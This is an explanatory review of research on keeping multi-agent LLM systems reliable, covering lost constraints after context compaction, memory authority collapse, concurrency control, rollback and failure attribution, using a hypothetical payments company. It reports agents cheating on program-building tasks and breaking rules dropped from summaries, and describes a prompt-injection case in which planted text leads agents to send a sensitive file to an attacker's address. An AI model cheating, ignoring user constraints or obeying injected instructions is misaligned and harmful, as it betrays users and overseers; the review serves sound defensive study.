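The researchers also checked whether the agents' summaries preserved three rules against cheating in the program-building tasks. The rules forbade copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that wasn't original. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the summaries were missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

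Those figures are worth working through, because they show how little an average rate predicts. After the first compaction, 0.92 of the three rules were missing, so 69% remained. If every later compaction independently removed the same share of the remaining rules, the share left after *n* compactions would be 0.693ⁿ:

| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share still present | Share expected from independent losses |
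|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 2.6% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 0.002% |

After ten compactions, 36% of the rules remained, rather than the 2–3% expected if losses were independent and occurred at one rate. Differences between models explain much of the gap. Over all compactions, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. As an illustration, if a third of runs never lost a rule and the rest lost 46% of their remaining rules at each compaction, an average of 69% of the rules would remain after one compaction and 33% after ten, close to what Salle and colleagues observed.

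A rule included in one summary may also be more likely to appear in the next, because it is now part of a short list instead of a long history. The later figures come only from runs long enough to be compacted that many times, so they may reflect a different mix of models than the earlier ones. For the hypothetical company, the average matters less than the results for its own model and harness.

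An agent can score well even after losing a rule because the two depend on different information. If it forgets which part of a program it has written, it can open the file and look. If a rule exists only in the user's message, the agent can't recover it from a file, and tests of the finished program don't check whether the agent followed it. Salle and colleagues looked for this pattern in 44 real programming sessions between people and Claude Code. They extracted 269 instructions and checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction such as "Don't pay this supplier yet" would belong to the last category, which had the highest loss. The last two rates are about six times the first, but the separate rates are rough because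 the 269 instructions were divided among seven categories.

Across all categories, 81% of the instructions survived, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, but the tests differed. Over a third of the real instructions described the product, which a summariser needs in order to continue. Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints, placed them at the start of a long history and mostly used smaller open models. Their 17% is therefore a poor estimate for a company using a strong model, but real sessions still lost more than a third of prohibitions, which is too many for payments.

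It is unclear how often lost rules lead to violations. In the inbox experiment, the agent's behaviour changed after compaction. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have started it. An agent that was already cheating may also have had little reason to restate the rule it was breaking.

### When a different model takes over

In most of these experiments, a model continues from its own summary. There is little evidence on hand-offs between different models. It comes mainly from programming tasks and covers accuracy and cost more than whether instructions are preserved.

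*AgentBaton* (2026) reports tests in which one model took over a task from another partway through. The researchers replayed the first model's recorded actions to restore its files, then let the second model continue with either the earlier transcript in its context or a log file it could consult. When a cheaper model handed over to a more capable one, the log file generally gave equal or better accuracy and usually cost much less.

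In the other direction, the cheaper model usually did better with the transcript when it took over from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Results with GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed, possibly because its transcript doesn't include its full reasoning and so contains less that another model can use.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) also finds that the direction of the hand-off matters. When a stronger coding model took over from a weaker one, giving it less of the weaker model's history improved the balance of cost and quality. Summarizing the history was better for saving money, while removing it altogether was better for recovering quality. The stronger model may do better when it doesn't inherit the weaker model's mistakes. But the discarded history may also contain instructions the user gave while the weaker model was working, so a harness that removes it would have to pass those on separately.

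Two further experiments changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The agent solved 50.5% of them with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B. This suggests that the choice of summariser matters, but the 6.5-point gap between best and worst is small and would be only 13 of the 200 problems in the paper's main evaluation.

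Salle and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries for a paper-reproduction task. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to 0.18 and GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain the difference. A company that changes one model in such a pair should retest the hand-off, even if both models have done well in other combinations.

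### Memories that lose their limits

A summary can preserve a statement but lose the information that determines what an agent may do with it. Suppose a supplier emails an agent to say that its invoices no longer need a purchase order. If the agent saves this for later runs as "this supplier's invoices need no purchase order", it looks like a company rule. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. An outsider's statement is wrongly given the force of a user's instruction, which is an error even if the statement is true and not malicious.

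To measure it, the researchers built 350 pairs of histories from 50 recorded customer-service runs. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, and in the other it came only from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models each wrote memories from the histories using seven sets of instructions, making 49 combinations. Five of the sets were adapted from existing memory systems.

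In 48 of the 49, at least one unauthorised claim ended up as a memory that implied more authority than its source had. The rate in those 48 ranged from 2.6% to 44.3% of cases. The exception was no better at preserving sources, because it had omitted all 350 of the unauthorised claims. The averages over all 49 combinations show the same weakness:

| What happened to the unauthorised claim | Share of cases |
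|---|---|
| Omitted from memory | 74.0% |
| Stored with its limits intact | 8.2% |
| Stored with too much authority | 17.8% |

Claims that reached memory lost their limits about two-thirds of the time. Better instructions to the memory writer helped. When the models were required to store the claim, 55.8% of cases ended in too much authority, compared with 9.9% when they were also told to preserve the source and any endorsement.

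Zhan and colleagues then gave models a stored claim without its source and a task that depended on it. The models took the same action in 50.3% of unauthorised cases and 49.4% of authorised ones, so they had no way to tell the two kinds of case apart. Describing the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of prohibited actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a correct, separate label stating the claim's authority reduced it to 5.8%, and using both reduced it to 2.7%.

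In a complete test, one model wrote the memories and acted on them, and another predicted the labels. Without labels, the agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases. With them it took none, and it completed 140 authorised tasks instead of 139. This is a strong result, but for only one selected pair of models. In the 70 of those cases that the researchers had held back as a final test, labels reduced prohibited actions from 10 to none, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% with labels.

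Even with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases when the source was missing from the text, so guaranteeing compliance requires the harness to enforce the labels. Labels can also be too restrictive. Giving every memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation reduced prohibited actions to 5.1%, but it also reduced permitted ones.

The effect of the labels also depends on the policy behind them. In this benchmark, nothing a tool returned could authorise an action. At the invented company, that would put the supplier register in the same category as an email from a stranger, unless the company labelled the register differently. Labels also can't restore claims that were never stored in memory, and in the complete test the memory writer stored only 256 of the 350 claims that users had authorised.

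### Pinned constraints

The most direct way to preserve user instructions is pinning, in which the harness stores them in a list separate from the summary and adds that list to the context after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any side constraint to such a list. Across the three kinds of history they tested, 90.3–95.1% of the constraints survived this way, compared with 1.1–11.6% in the summaries alone.

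The researchers also asked a model to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. The share of correct choices rose from about 54%, little better than chance, to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Reading the user messages took from a fraction of a second to about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

Pinning still leaves several gaps. The small model missed 5–10% of the constraints. It read only user messages, so it would miss an instruction that the purchasing manager emailed and A opened with a tool. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the program adds constraints to the list but has no step for removing them. Once the supplier has replaced the broken parts, an old entry could block a payment that the manager now wants. An agent can also break a rule it has just read, as the inbox experiment showed.

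Reading emails for instructions would solve one problem, but an attacker could then write a "constraint" of their own. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting constraints from trusted user messages before any untrusted text enters the context. To trust the manager's email, the company would have to rely on something other than its wording, such as a verified sender.

A simpler option is to keep every user message word for word. The tool-using agent histories that Wang and colleagues collected contained about nine user messages per 100,000 tokens, and the research tasks contained one, so the messages might take up little room. Ordinary chats contained about 257, which is far too many to keep word for word.

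Whether constraints are lost seems to depend on whether the user's own words stay in the context. This may also resolve a disagreement about the cause of the losses. Shah and Kathrotia infer that constraints disappear because of rewriting, not shortening, citing an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But according to Salle and colleagues, both methods in that experiment kept the original task prompt. Wang and colleagues' method of keeping the last five turns rewrites nothing, and it still lost nearly everything.

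### Checking a summary against the original

Before the harness discards the old context, it can also compare the summary with the original. A program can match invoice and account numbers, but it can't check whether "hold this payment until the parts arrive" keeps its meaning when a model rephrases it as "parts expected soon".

Shah and Kathrotia tested their prototype on all kinds of transfer, and its fixed checks caught 110 of 120 planted faults. The ten they missed were all constraints lost when a summary paraphrased them but kept the identifiers. Adding model-based checks raised the total to 118, with no false alarms in 120 harmless runs. The researchers wrote both the faults and the checks, so other harnesses may not do as well. A checking model also reads untrusted text, in which an attacker can place instructions to it.

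Chen and colleagues test a summary against the agent's own next steps. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues for a few steps with the full history. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and the plan those steps relied on. If something is missing, the system repairs the summary before using it. With Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of solved problems by 6.4 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the threshold. The improvement came from the check, since letting the agent continue while the summary was written brought no such gain without the judge.

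Jiang and colleagues turn a similar idea into a training signal. Let *p* be the model's probabilities for its next action given the full history, and *q* its probabilities given the summary. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over the possible actions *a*:

*D* = Σ *q*(*a*) ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

Suppose B can either pay or hold the disputed invoice. It has a 1% chance of paying when given the full history and a 90% chance when given the summary. Then *D* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8. If the summary had left B's probabilities unchanged, *D* would be zero. The actual method calculates *D* for each token the agent writes and rewards summaries that keep the total low. It improved a small model's results on two benchmarks by 4.6 and 4.3 percentage points over training on task success alone.

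Checks based on later behaviour detect missing information only if it matters soon. In Chen and colleagues' programming tasks, 88% of the errors appeared within three steps, and the system couldn't recover from those that appeared after its checking window. Jiang and colleagues' measure runs longer, until the next compaction, but it too detects a lost instruction only if the agent faces a decision that the instruction affects. If the disputed supplier's next invoice arrives four hours later, a summary without the manager's instruction could pass either test.

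## How are shared data kept consistent?

A complete context can still be wrong if the facts have changed since the agent read them. Model B's context may correctly show that a supplier had received £6,000 by ten o'clock, although another payment has since raised the total to £10,000.

Shared data are consistent when three things agree: what each agent believes, what the shared records and memory hold, and what the outside systems contain. At the invented company, these are the total in B's context, the total in the company's database and the payments the bank has actually made. They can come apart in four ways:

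| Failure | Example at the company | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on out-of-date data | B pays into an account that the supplier closed last week | Version checks, locks, revoking old memories |
| Overwriting another agent's work | Two agents each add a payment to the same total, and only one addition survives | Version checks, locks |
| Repeating an action in a retry | The bank's reply never arrives, so the harness sends the payment again | Idempotency keys |
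| Leaving a task half done | The bank pays, but the harness crashes before marking the invoice as paid | Transactions, compensating actions, checkpoints |

Most of the remedies come from databases, which have had these problems for decades. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) argue that agent software has mostly not adopted them. The software records the order in which tasks run, but not which data each task reads and writes.

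These failures can happen even when no model makes a mistake. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services together. Agent 1 had to repair every service running a faulty version of its program, and Agent 2 had to set up a trial copy of one service, running the same version as the original. Agent 1 listed the services before the trial copy existed. Agent 2 then read the original's version number, which was still the faulty one, and built the copy from it. Agent 1 repaired the services on its list, and both agents reported success. The trial copy still had the faulty version and would have received customers' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the right version.

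Lyu and colleagues therefore aim for serializability. A run is serializable if its result matches what the agents would have produced by working one after another, in some order.

### Version checks

Suppose two copies of model B work at the same time and share one stored total of today's payments to a supplier. The total is £6,000, the limit is £10,000, and each copy has a £4,000 invoice from the supplier. Both copies read £6,000, add £4,000 and find that the new total is within the limit. Both pay, so the supplier has now received £14,000. Both then write £10,000 to the database, so the record incorrectly shows that the company stayed within the limit.

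To prevent this, the database can store a version number with the total and raise it at every change. A harness may then write a new total only if the version is the one it read:

| Time | Event | Stored total | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | B1's harness reads the total | £6,000 | 7 |
| 10:00:01 | B2's harness reads the total | £6,000 | 7 |
| 10:00:02 | B1's harness asks to write £10,000 if the version is still 7, and the database accepts | £10,000 | 8 |
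| 10:00:03 | B2's harness asks to write £10,000 if the version is still 7, and the database refuses | £10,000 | 8 |
| 10:00:04 | B2's harness reads the total again, calculates £14,000 and blocks the payment | £10,000 | 8 |

The harness must write the new total before it pays, to reserve £4,000 of the limit. If both copies paid first, the database would still reject B2's update, but only after both payments had gone out. The database must also compare the version and change the total in one indivisible step. If the bank later rejects B1's payment, the harness must release the reservation.

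After a refusal here, the harness only has to repeat a read and an addition. Much more work is lost if a model has spent ten minutes working from the old value.

Version checks also protect only the data they cover. Suppose A marks a supplier as disputed after checking that no payment is in progress, while B starts a payment after checking that there is no dispute. They change different records, so a version check on each changed record passes, and the company pays the disputed supplier. To prevent this, B's write must also fail if the dispute record has changed since B read it.

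Mraz and colleagues call everything a task reads and writes its "footprint". Two tasks conflict if one writes something the other reads or writes. A harness can't list an agent's footprint in advance, because the agent decides what to read as it works. The harness may also fail to detect some reads. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, a system that reconstructed agents' reads from network traffic, but 74% of the reads in its programming tasks did not appear in that traffic.

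### Locks and slow models

A lock makes the second agent wait. B1's harness locks the total, reads it, writes £10,000 and releases the lock. B2's harness can read the total only after that, and it finds that another £4,000 would exceed the limit. In the standard scheme, two-phase locking, several agents can share a lock for reading, but an agent needs an exclusive lock to write and keeps all its locks until it has finished.

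This works well in databases because their transactions take microseconds. *Position* (2026), an argument for better coordination of agents, contrasts these with model calls, which take seconds to minutes. If every agent held the lock on a record for two minutes, at most 30 agents an hour could change that record. The company can avoid this delay for the daily total because the harness can check the limit without a model and needs the lock only during the check. It can't avoid the delay when the data must stay the same while a model reasons about it.

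Agents also tend to read a lot of data before they act, so they hold many shared locks. If B1 and B2 both hold a shared lock on the total and both try to write to it, each waits for the other to release its lock. The system then has to cancel one of them, undo its work and start it again.

Lyu and colleagues measured these overheads on ten pairs of tasks. They took the first task in each pair from a benchmark, five from one of office work and five from one of cluster repair, and wrote the second to conflict with it. A DeepSeek model ran each pair ten times under each method. The version check in this test covered everything an agent had read, and a conflict made the agent restart its whole task.

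| Method | Main problem | Speed, compared with one agent at a time | Tokens, compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Only 13% of trials correct | About 1.5× | About the same |
| Locks | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04× | Higher |
| Version check on all reads | 0.95 restarts per trial | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| Notification and repair | Correctness about 5% lower | 1.4× | 1.15× |

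Locks and version checks made the results far more accurate, but they removed almost all the benefit of running two agents at once. For tasks that conflict this much, a company could run the agents one after the other. The test doesn't measure how often ordinary tasks conflict, because it included only pairs of tasks designed to conflict.

### Repairing a conflict

The last method in the table is CoAgent itself. A language model can judge whether a change matters to its plan, which an ordinary database program can't, and CoAgent relies on this:

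1. At the start, the harness gives each agent a fixed place in an order.
2. The agents work at the same time, and the harness records what each one reads and writes.
3. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, the harness sends the later agent the new value.
4. The later agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value and redoes only the affected actions.
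5. If two changes reach the outside system in the wrong order, the harness undoes them and applies them again in the right one.

In the cluster case, the harness notified agent 2 that agent 1 had repaired the service, and agent 2 corrected the trial copy with a single command. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one at a time, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with a restart.

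Without a fixed order, notifications could go back and forth forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, agent 1 has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 has to set *y* to half of *x*. Agent 1 sets *x* to 4, so agent 2 sets *y* to 2, so agent 1 changes *x* to 1, and so on. If agent 1 comes first in the order, only agent 2 receives notifications. The run ends with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, as it would if the agents had worked in turn.

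The weak point is the model's judgement. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. Enforcing the supplier limit doesn't require this kind of judgement, so the company would do better to use a version check.

Mraz and colleagues tried a different repair on a programming task in which several agents removed an outdated argument from Django, a framework for building websites. Two agents can edit the same test file, and one can silently overwrite the other's setup while the tests still pass. An agent that starts after an earlier task has ended can also write code that uses something that task deleted.

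When the agents worked one after another, they made no errors. Running them in parallel in the planned order cut the running time by about 40% but caused errors of both kinds. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the dependencies it had missed. The corrected plan succeeded with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version. However, the planner had a failed plan to learn from, and a company can't always risk a failure.

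In the easiest of the three other tasks, agents without any coordination corrected each other's errors and finished up to 2.4 times faster. In the other two, the planner had misunderstood the problem, and no order of execution fixed its plan. All these figures are averages over only five runs.

### Keys for repeated requests

If the harness sends a payment and receives no reply, it can't tell whether the request or the reply went missing. Sending the payment again might pay the supplier twice, and not sending it might leave the invoice unpaid. An idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action, resolves this:

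1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for the payment of invoice 31 and saves it.
2. It sends the key to the bank with the request.
3. The bank pays and stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
5. The bank finds the key, makes no second payment and returns the stored result.

Marking an invoice as paid doesn't need a key, because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Adding £4,000 to a total does need one, since a repeat would change the total again. For actions like this, the outside system has to support keys and keep them for at least as long as a harness might retry. Whether the retry may also reuse the original approval is a separate question.

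The choice of key matters because agents also repeat work when there is no technical fault. In the purchasing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent repeated a finished step after the user mentioned it again under a new work-order number, although the user had not asked for it to be redone. A key based on the work-order number would not have prevented this, because the number was new. A key based on the step itself would have, but the harness would then need a way to issue a new key when the user does want the step repeated.

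The same difficulty arises when a crashed agent restarts. The model may choose a different action or word the same request differently the second time, so the key can't depend on the model's text. Mraz and colleagues propose deriving keys from an identifier for the whole task. They also propose logging every model output and tool result, so that a restarted task can reuse them up to the point of failure instead of asking the model again.

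### Transactions and held actions

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The company's harness could reserve £4,000 of the daily limit and mark the invoice "payment in progress" in one transaction. If the harness crashed between the two changes, the database would undo the first.

The bank isn't part of the company's database, so the transaction can't include the payment. If the harness crashes just after the bank has paid, the invoice still shows "payment in progress". When the harness restarts, it has to use the saved key to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

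*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. It defines an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of the model's context, an action and the resulting feedback. The transaction commits, making its results final, only if the task's conditions hold and every fixed rule remains satisfied. At the company, one condition might be that the bank has confirmed the payment, and one fixed rule would be the daily limit. However, a harness can discard a failed transaction cleanly only if its effects have stayed private, and a payment's effects have not, because the money has already moved by the time the bank confirms it.

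One way to keep them private is to hold outside actions in a queue. B requests the payment and continues with its other work. When the task is complete, a program checks the queued payment against the limit, the approval and the purchasing manager's instructions, then releases or discards it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system called Cordon, which reduced irreversible mistakes by holding actions for validation.

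Mraz and colleagues want outside services to offer something similar, a pattern called try-confirm-cancel. The bank would set £4,000 aside at the first request, pay it out after a confirmation and release it after a cancellation. The bank would also need a time limit, in case the harness never replied. A short limit would cancel the work of an agent that legitimately takes hours, but the company's money would be tied up for longer if the limit were long.

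The agent also can't see the result of an action while it is held. An agent repairing a cluster has to see the effect of each change before it knows what to do next, so holding its changes in a queue would stop its work. This method is much better suited to payments at the end of a task.

### Compensating actions

When a task has to make real changes as it goes, the harness can pair each step with an action that compensates for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem described such sequences in 1987 and called them sagas. Suppose the company pays for goods and then has to book a courier to collect them:

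| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve £4,000 of the daily limit | Subtract £4,000 from the stored total |
| Mark the invoice "payment in progress" | Mark it "unpaid" |
| Pay the supplier £4,000 | Ask the supplier to return £4,000 |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking |

If no courier is available, the harness undoes the earlier steps in reverse order. It requests a refund from the supplier, marks the invoice as unpaid and subtracts £4,000 from the total. It should wait for the refund to arrive before changing the total, because until then the supplier still has the money.

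Compensation reverses a single change instead of restoring an old value. Suppose this payment raised the total from £2,000 to £6,000, and another agent then paid £3,000, bringing it to £9,000. The harness would get the correct total of £5,000 by subtracting £4,000, whereas restoring the old £2,000 would erase the other agent's payment from the record. The saga doesn't correct any decisions other agents made in the meantime based on the £9,000 total, such as refusing an invoice that would now fit within the limit.

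SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents that carry out a plan step by step. According to Lyu and colleagues, it covers a single agent's sequence of steps and has no mechanism for keeping several agents consistent. A company that runs B1 and B2 together would still need version checks or locks.

Someone also has to write the compensating actions, often before a failure occurs, because a deleted database, for example, can't be restored unless a copy exists. Lyu and colleagues therefore divide each tool into three parts. The first saves what the reversal will need, the second makes the change and the third can undo it. In a separate test with 71 cluster-repair tasks, a model built such tools as needed, and all 12 tools that changed the cluster had a working reversal. Clusters are a favourable case because an agent can often undo a change by restoring the previous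 settings.

### Memory that has gone out of date

Shared memory can preserve an error long after the run that caused it. Suppose the agents store a supplier's account number as 417, and the supplier then switches to account 902. If the memory only adds entries, it holds both numbers, and a search for the supplier's account may return either.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that such append-only memory did worse than no memory at all once facts had changed. It comes from Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, who had simulated agents choose tools for a series of tasks. Which tool worked depended on a hidden rule, and partway through the series the researchers reversed it. They repeated this with 50 random seeds of 160 tasks each, then with programs that opened real files, and finally with user preferences instead of tools. These are the success rates after the reversal:

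| Test | Append-only memory | No memory | Memory that revokes contradicted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools, simulated | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Choosing tools, real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

In these three tests, fixed programs rather than a language model made the choices, so that differences between the methods would reflect only the memory. The results show that an agent that follows its old memories will do worse than one with no memory, but they don't show how often a real model would follow them. In the preference test, even the revoking memory did not do measurably better than no memory over the whole series.

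Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer 300 questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with memory that revokes outdated facts. Replacing each old fact with the newest also gave 89.0%, so this simpler method may be enough for a company whose memory receives clear, dated updates.

Revocation is more useful when the agent has to infer from failures that a fact has changed. In TEPA, each entry has a key, such as "account of supplier X", and a value. The program counts the observations that support the entry, *s*, and those that contradict it, *f*, and estimates the chance that it is still valid:

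*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The program revokes the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with ten supporting observations would survive 24 contradictions, because *q* would still be 11/36, or about 0.31. The program therefore also revokes the entry if fewer than 34% of its recent results were successes. It keeps revoked entries in an archive for auditors, outside the agent's normal searches.

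Waiting for several failures is reasonable when the agent is choosing between tools, but not when a bank account may have changed, because each failure would be a misdirected payment. The harness should read the account number from the company's register just before it pays, whatever the shared memory contains.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state that the harness can return to. If an agent damages a set of files, the harness restores the last good copy and lets the agent try again. But restoring the files leaves the failed attempt in the conversation, and rewinding the conversation doesn't repair the files. The harness has to save and restore both together, along with anything the agent wrote to shared memory in between. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which checkpoints of files and running programs restored the local state when rewinding the conversation had failed.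 The harness doesn't have to save a checkpoint after every turn, because most turns change nothing that a recovery would need.

Abandoned work may also survive a rollback in the KV cache on the model's server. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports 25 changed decisions in 63 cases. In the paper's main test, an agent had to send a sensitive file to the company's finance desk, but it first read a text that named an attacker's address as the recipient. The application rejected this branch of the work and deleted it from the conversation, then asked the agent to send the file.

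The researchers deleted a rejected branch from the conversation, then ran each case once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation. The model received the same new text both times, and the attacker's address was not in it. The agents sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. They sent it in the same 25 cases when the rejected branch was still in the conversation, so deleting the branch but keeping the old cache prevented none of the failures. When the researchers replaced the attacker's address in the cache with neutral words of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared.

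The 63 cases come from seven openly available models, each tested with nine versions of the planted text. Two models failed in all nine cases, a third failed in six, a fourth failed in one, and the other three never failed. The overall failure rate of 40% is therefore a poor guide to any particular model. The agents also failed in 7 of the 21 cases where the text mentioned a recipient but didn't give an order.

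Zhang and Yang tried an instruction to distrust rejected content in 45 cases, and it reduced the failures from 25 to 14. When they used the rollback function of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, without this instruction, 25 of 45 cases failed. LangGraph restored the conversation correctly, but it doesn't control the server's cache.

Restoring the cache of the affected session prevented every failure. Zhang and Yang estimate that, in one shared setting, this would take about a tenth of a second, while clearing the whole server's cache would take 6.5 seconds and slow down 63 other users.

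The problem arises only if an application keeps using the same cache after the rollback. Many servers are safe because they reuse cached results only when the exact text appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang don't know how commercial providers handle this internally. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record which cache belongs to each checkpoint. If the provider hides this information, the harness can change the beginning of the prompt so that no old results match.

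### Actions that no rollback can reach

A checkpoint covers only what the harness can save and restore. Restoring one can't recall an email, take back a payment, withdraw a form the agent has submitted to another company's website, or make a recipient forget a trade secret. It may also fail to undo the effects of a technically reversible change if others have already acted on it. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that releases new software through an outside service, where other people may start using it before any later check finds the fault.

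CoAgent handles such actions by giving up some speed. Its tools for payments and external email are labeled irreversible, and the harness doesn't run them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. At the invented company, B2 could read its invoice while B1 was working, but it couldn't pay until B1 was done.

Some harnesses for web agents use a model to predict the result of an action before carrying it out. This may prevent some mistakes, but the prediction can be wrong.

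A harness can also delay the irreversible action until everything else in the task has succeeded. This works only if the task has one such action. If the company has to pay a new supplier and send the old one a notice ending its contract, one must come first. If the second then fails, no checkpoint can undo the first, and someone at the company has to decide what to do.

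## Can the record show which step caused a failure?

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that the cause of a failed run is hard to find because an agent can carry on after a bad decision, and the damage may appear only many steps later. An ordinary program usually stops with an error at the point of failure.

### The decisive step

Suppose an invoice gives the supplier's account number as 417 and model A misreads it:

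| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A opens the invoice |
| 2 | A enters the account number as 477 |
| 3 | A hands the case to model B |
| 4 | B pays £4,000 into account 477 |
| 5 | The bank confirms the payment |
| 6 | A week later, the supplier complains that it hasn't received the money |

The money goes astray at step 4 and the company learns of it at step 6, but the error began at step 2. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a counterfactual test for such cases. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run *τ*, replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one and let the later steps follow from the correction. Step *t* is decisive if:

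*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ* with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several steps pass the test, the earliest counts as the cause. Correcting step 2 would have sent the money to the right account. If B was supposed to check account numbers against the company's register, correcting step 4 would also have kept the money out of the wrong account, but step 2 still counts as the cause because it came first.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest action after which the task can no longer succeed. Anyone could have corrected the account number until B paid, so this definition would select step 4. Two investigators with the same complete record could therefore name different models, and both would be right by their own definition. The company can look at step 2 to find what to repair and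 at step 4 to see where a check could still have prevented the loss.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive step in Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents had been trying to answer questions that required web searches or work with files. A program had assembled most of the systems, and their logs had at most ten steps. The other logs came from Magentic-One, a system built by hand, and had up to 130 steps.

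Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, gave a reason, and noted whether they were certain. They were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. They discussed these until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total.

GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading all at once was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but its accuracy averaged only 14.2% across the two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6% under the same conditions. The accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

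Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, because there are fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading the hand-built system's logs all at once, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. GPT-4o often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Such verdicts can still be useful when combined across many failures. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures.

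### Accuracy in late 2026

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors and use a format based on OpenTelemetry. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of 18% of errors in information searches and 5% in programming tasks. Some traces were too long for other models to process. These scores date from spring 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

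Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, report a large improvement on Who&When by tracing dependencies between steps. Their method has four stages:

1. A program links each tool request to its result and each delegated task to its execution. A language model adds links wherever a step uses information from an earlier one.
2. The model marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
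3. It traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects.
4. It compares the candidates and judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved one of the rankings at step 12, an assistant compared them at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved table contained the missing film, but the assistant had left it out of the comparison, so DeFA selected step 16. The task isn't rerun, so the model only estimates what a correction would have done.

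| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 14.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, all at once (2026) | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 (2026) | 52.7% |
| Who&When, logs of 33–130 steps | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 17.2% |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | GLM-5.2, all at once | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 80.3% |

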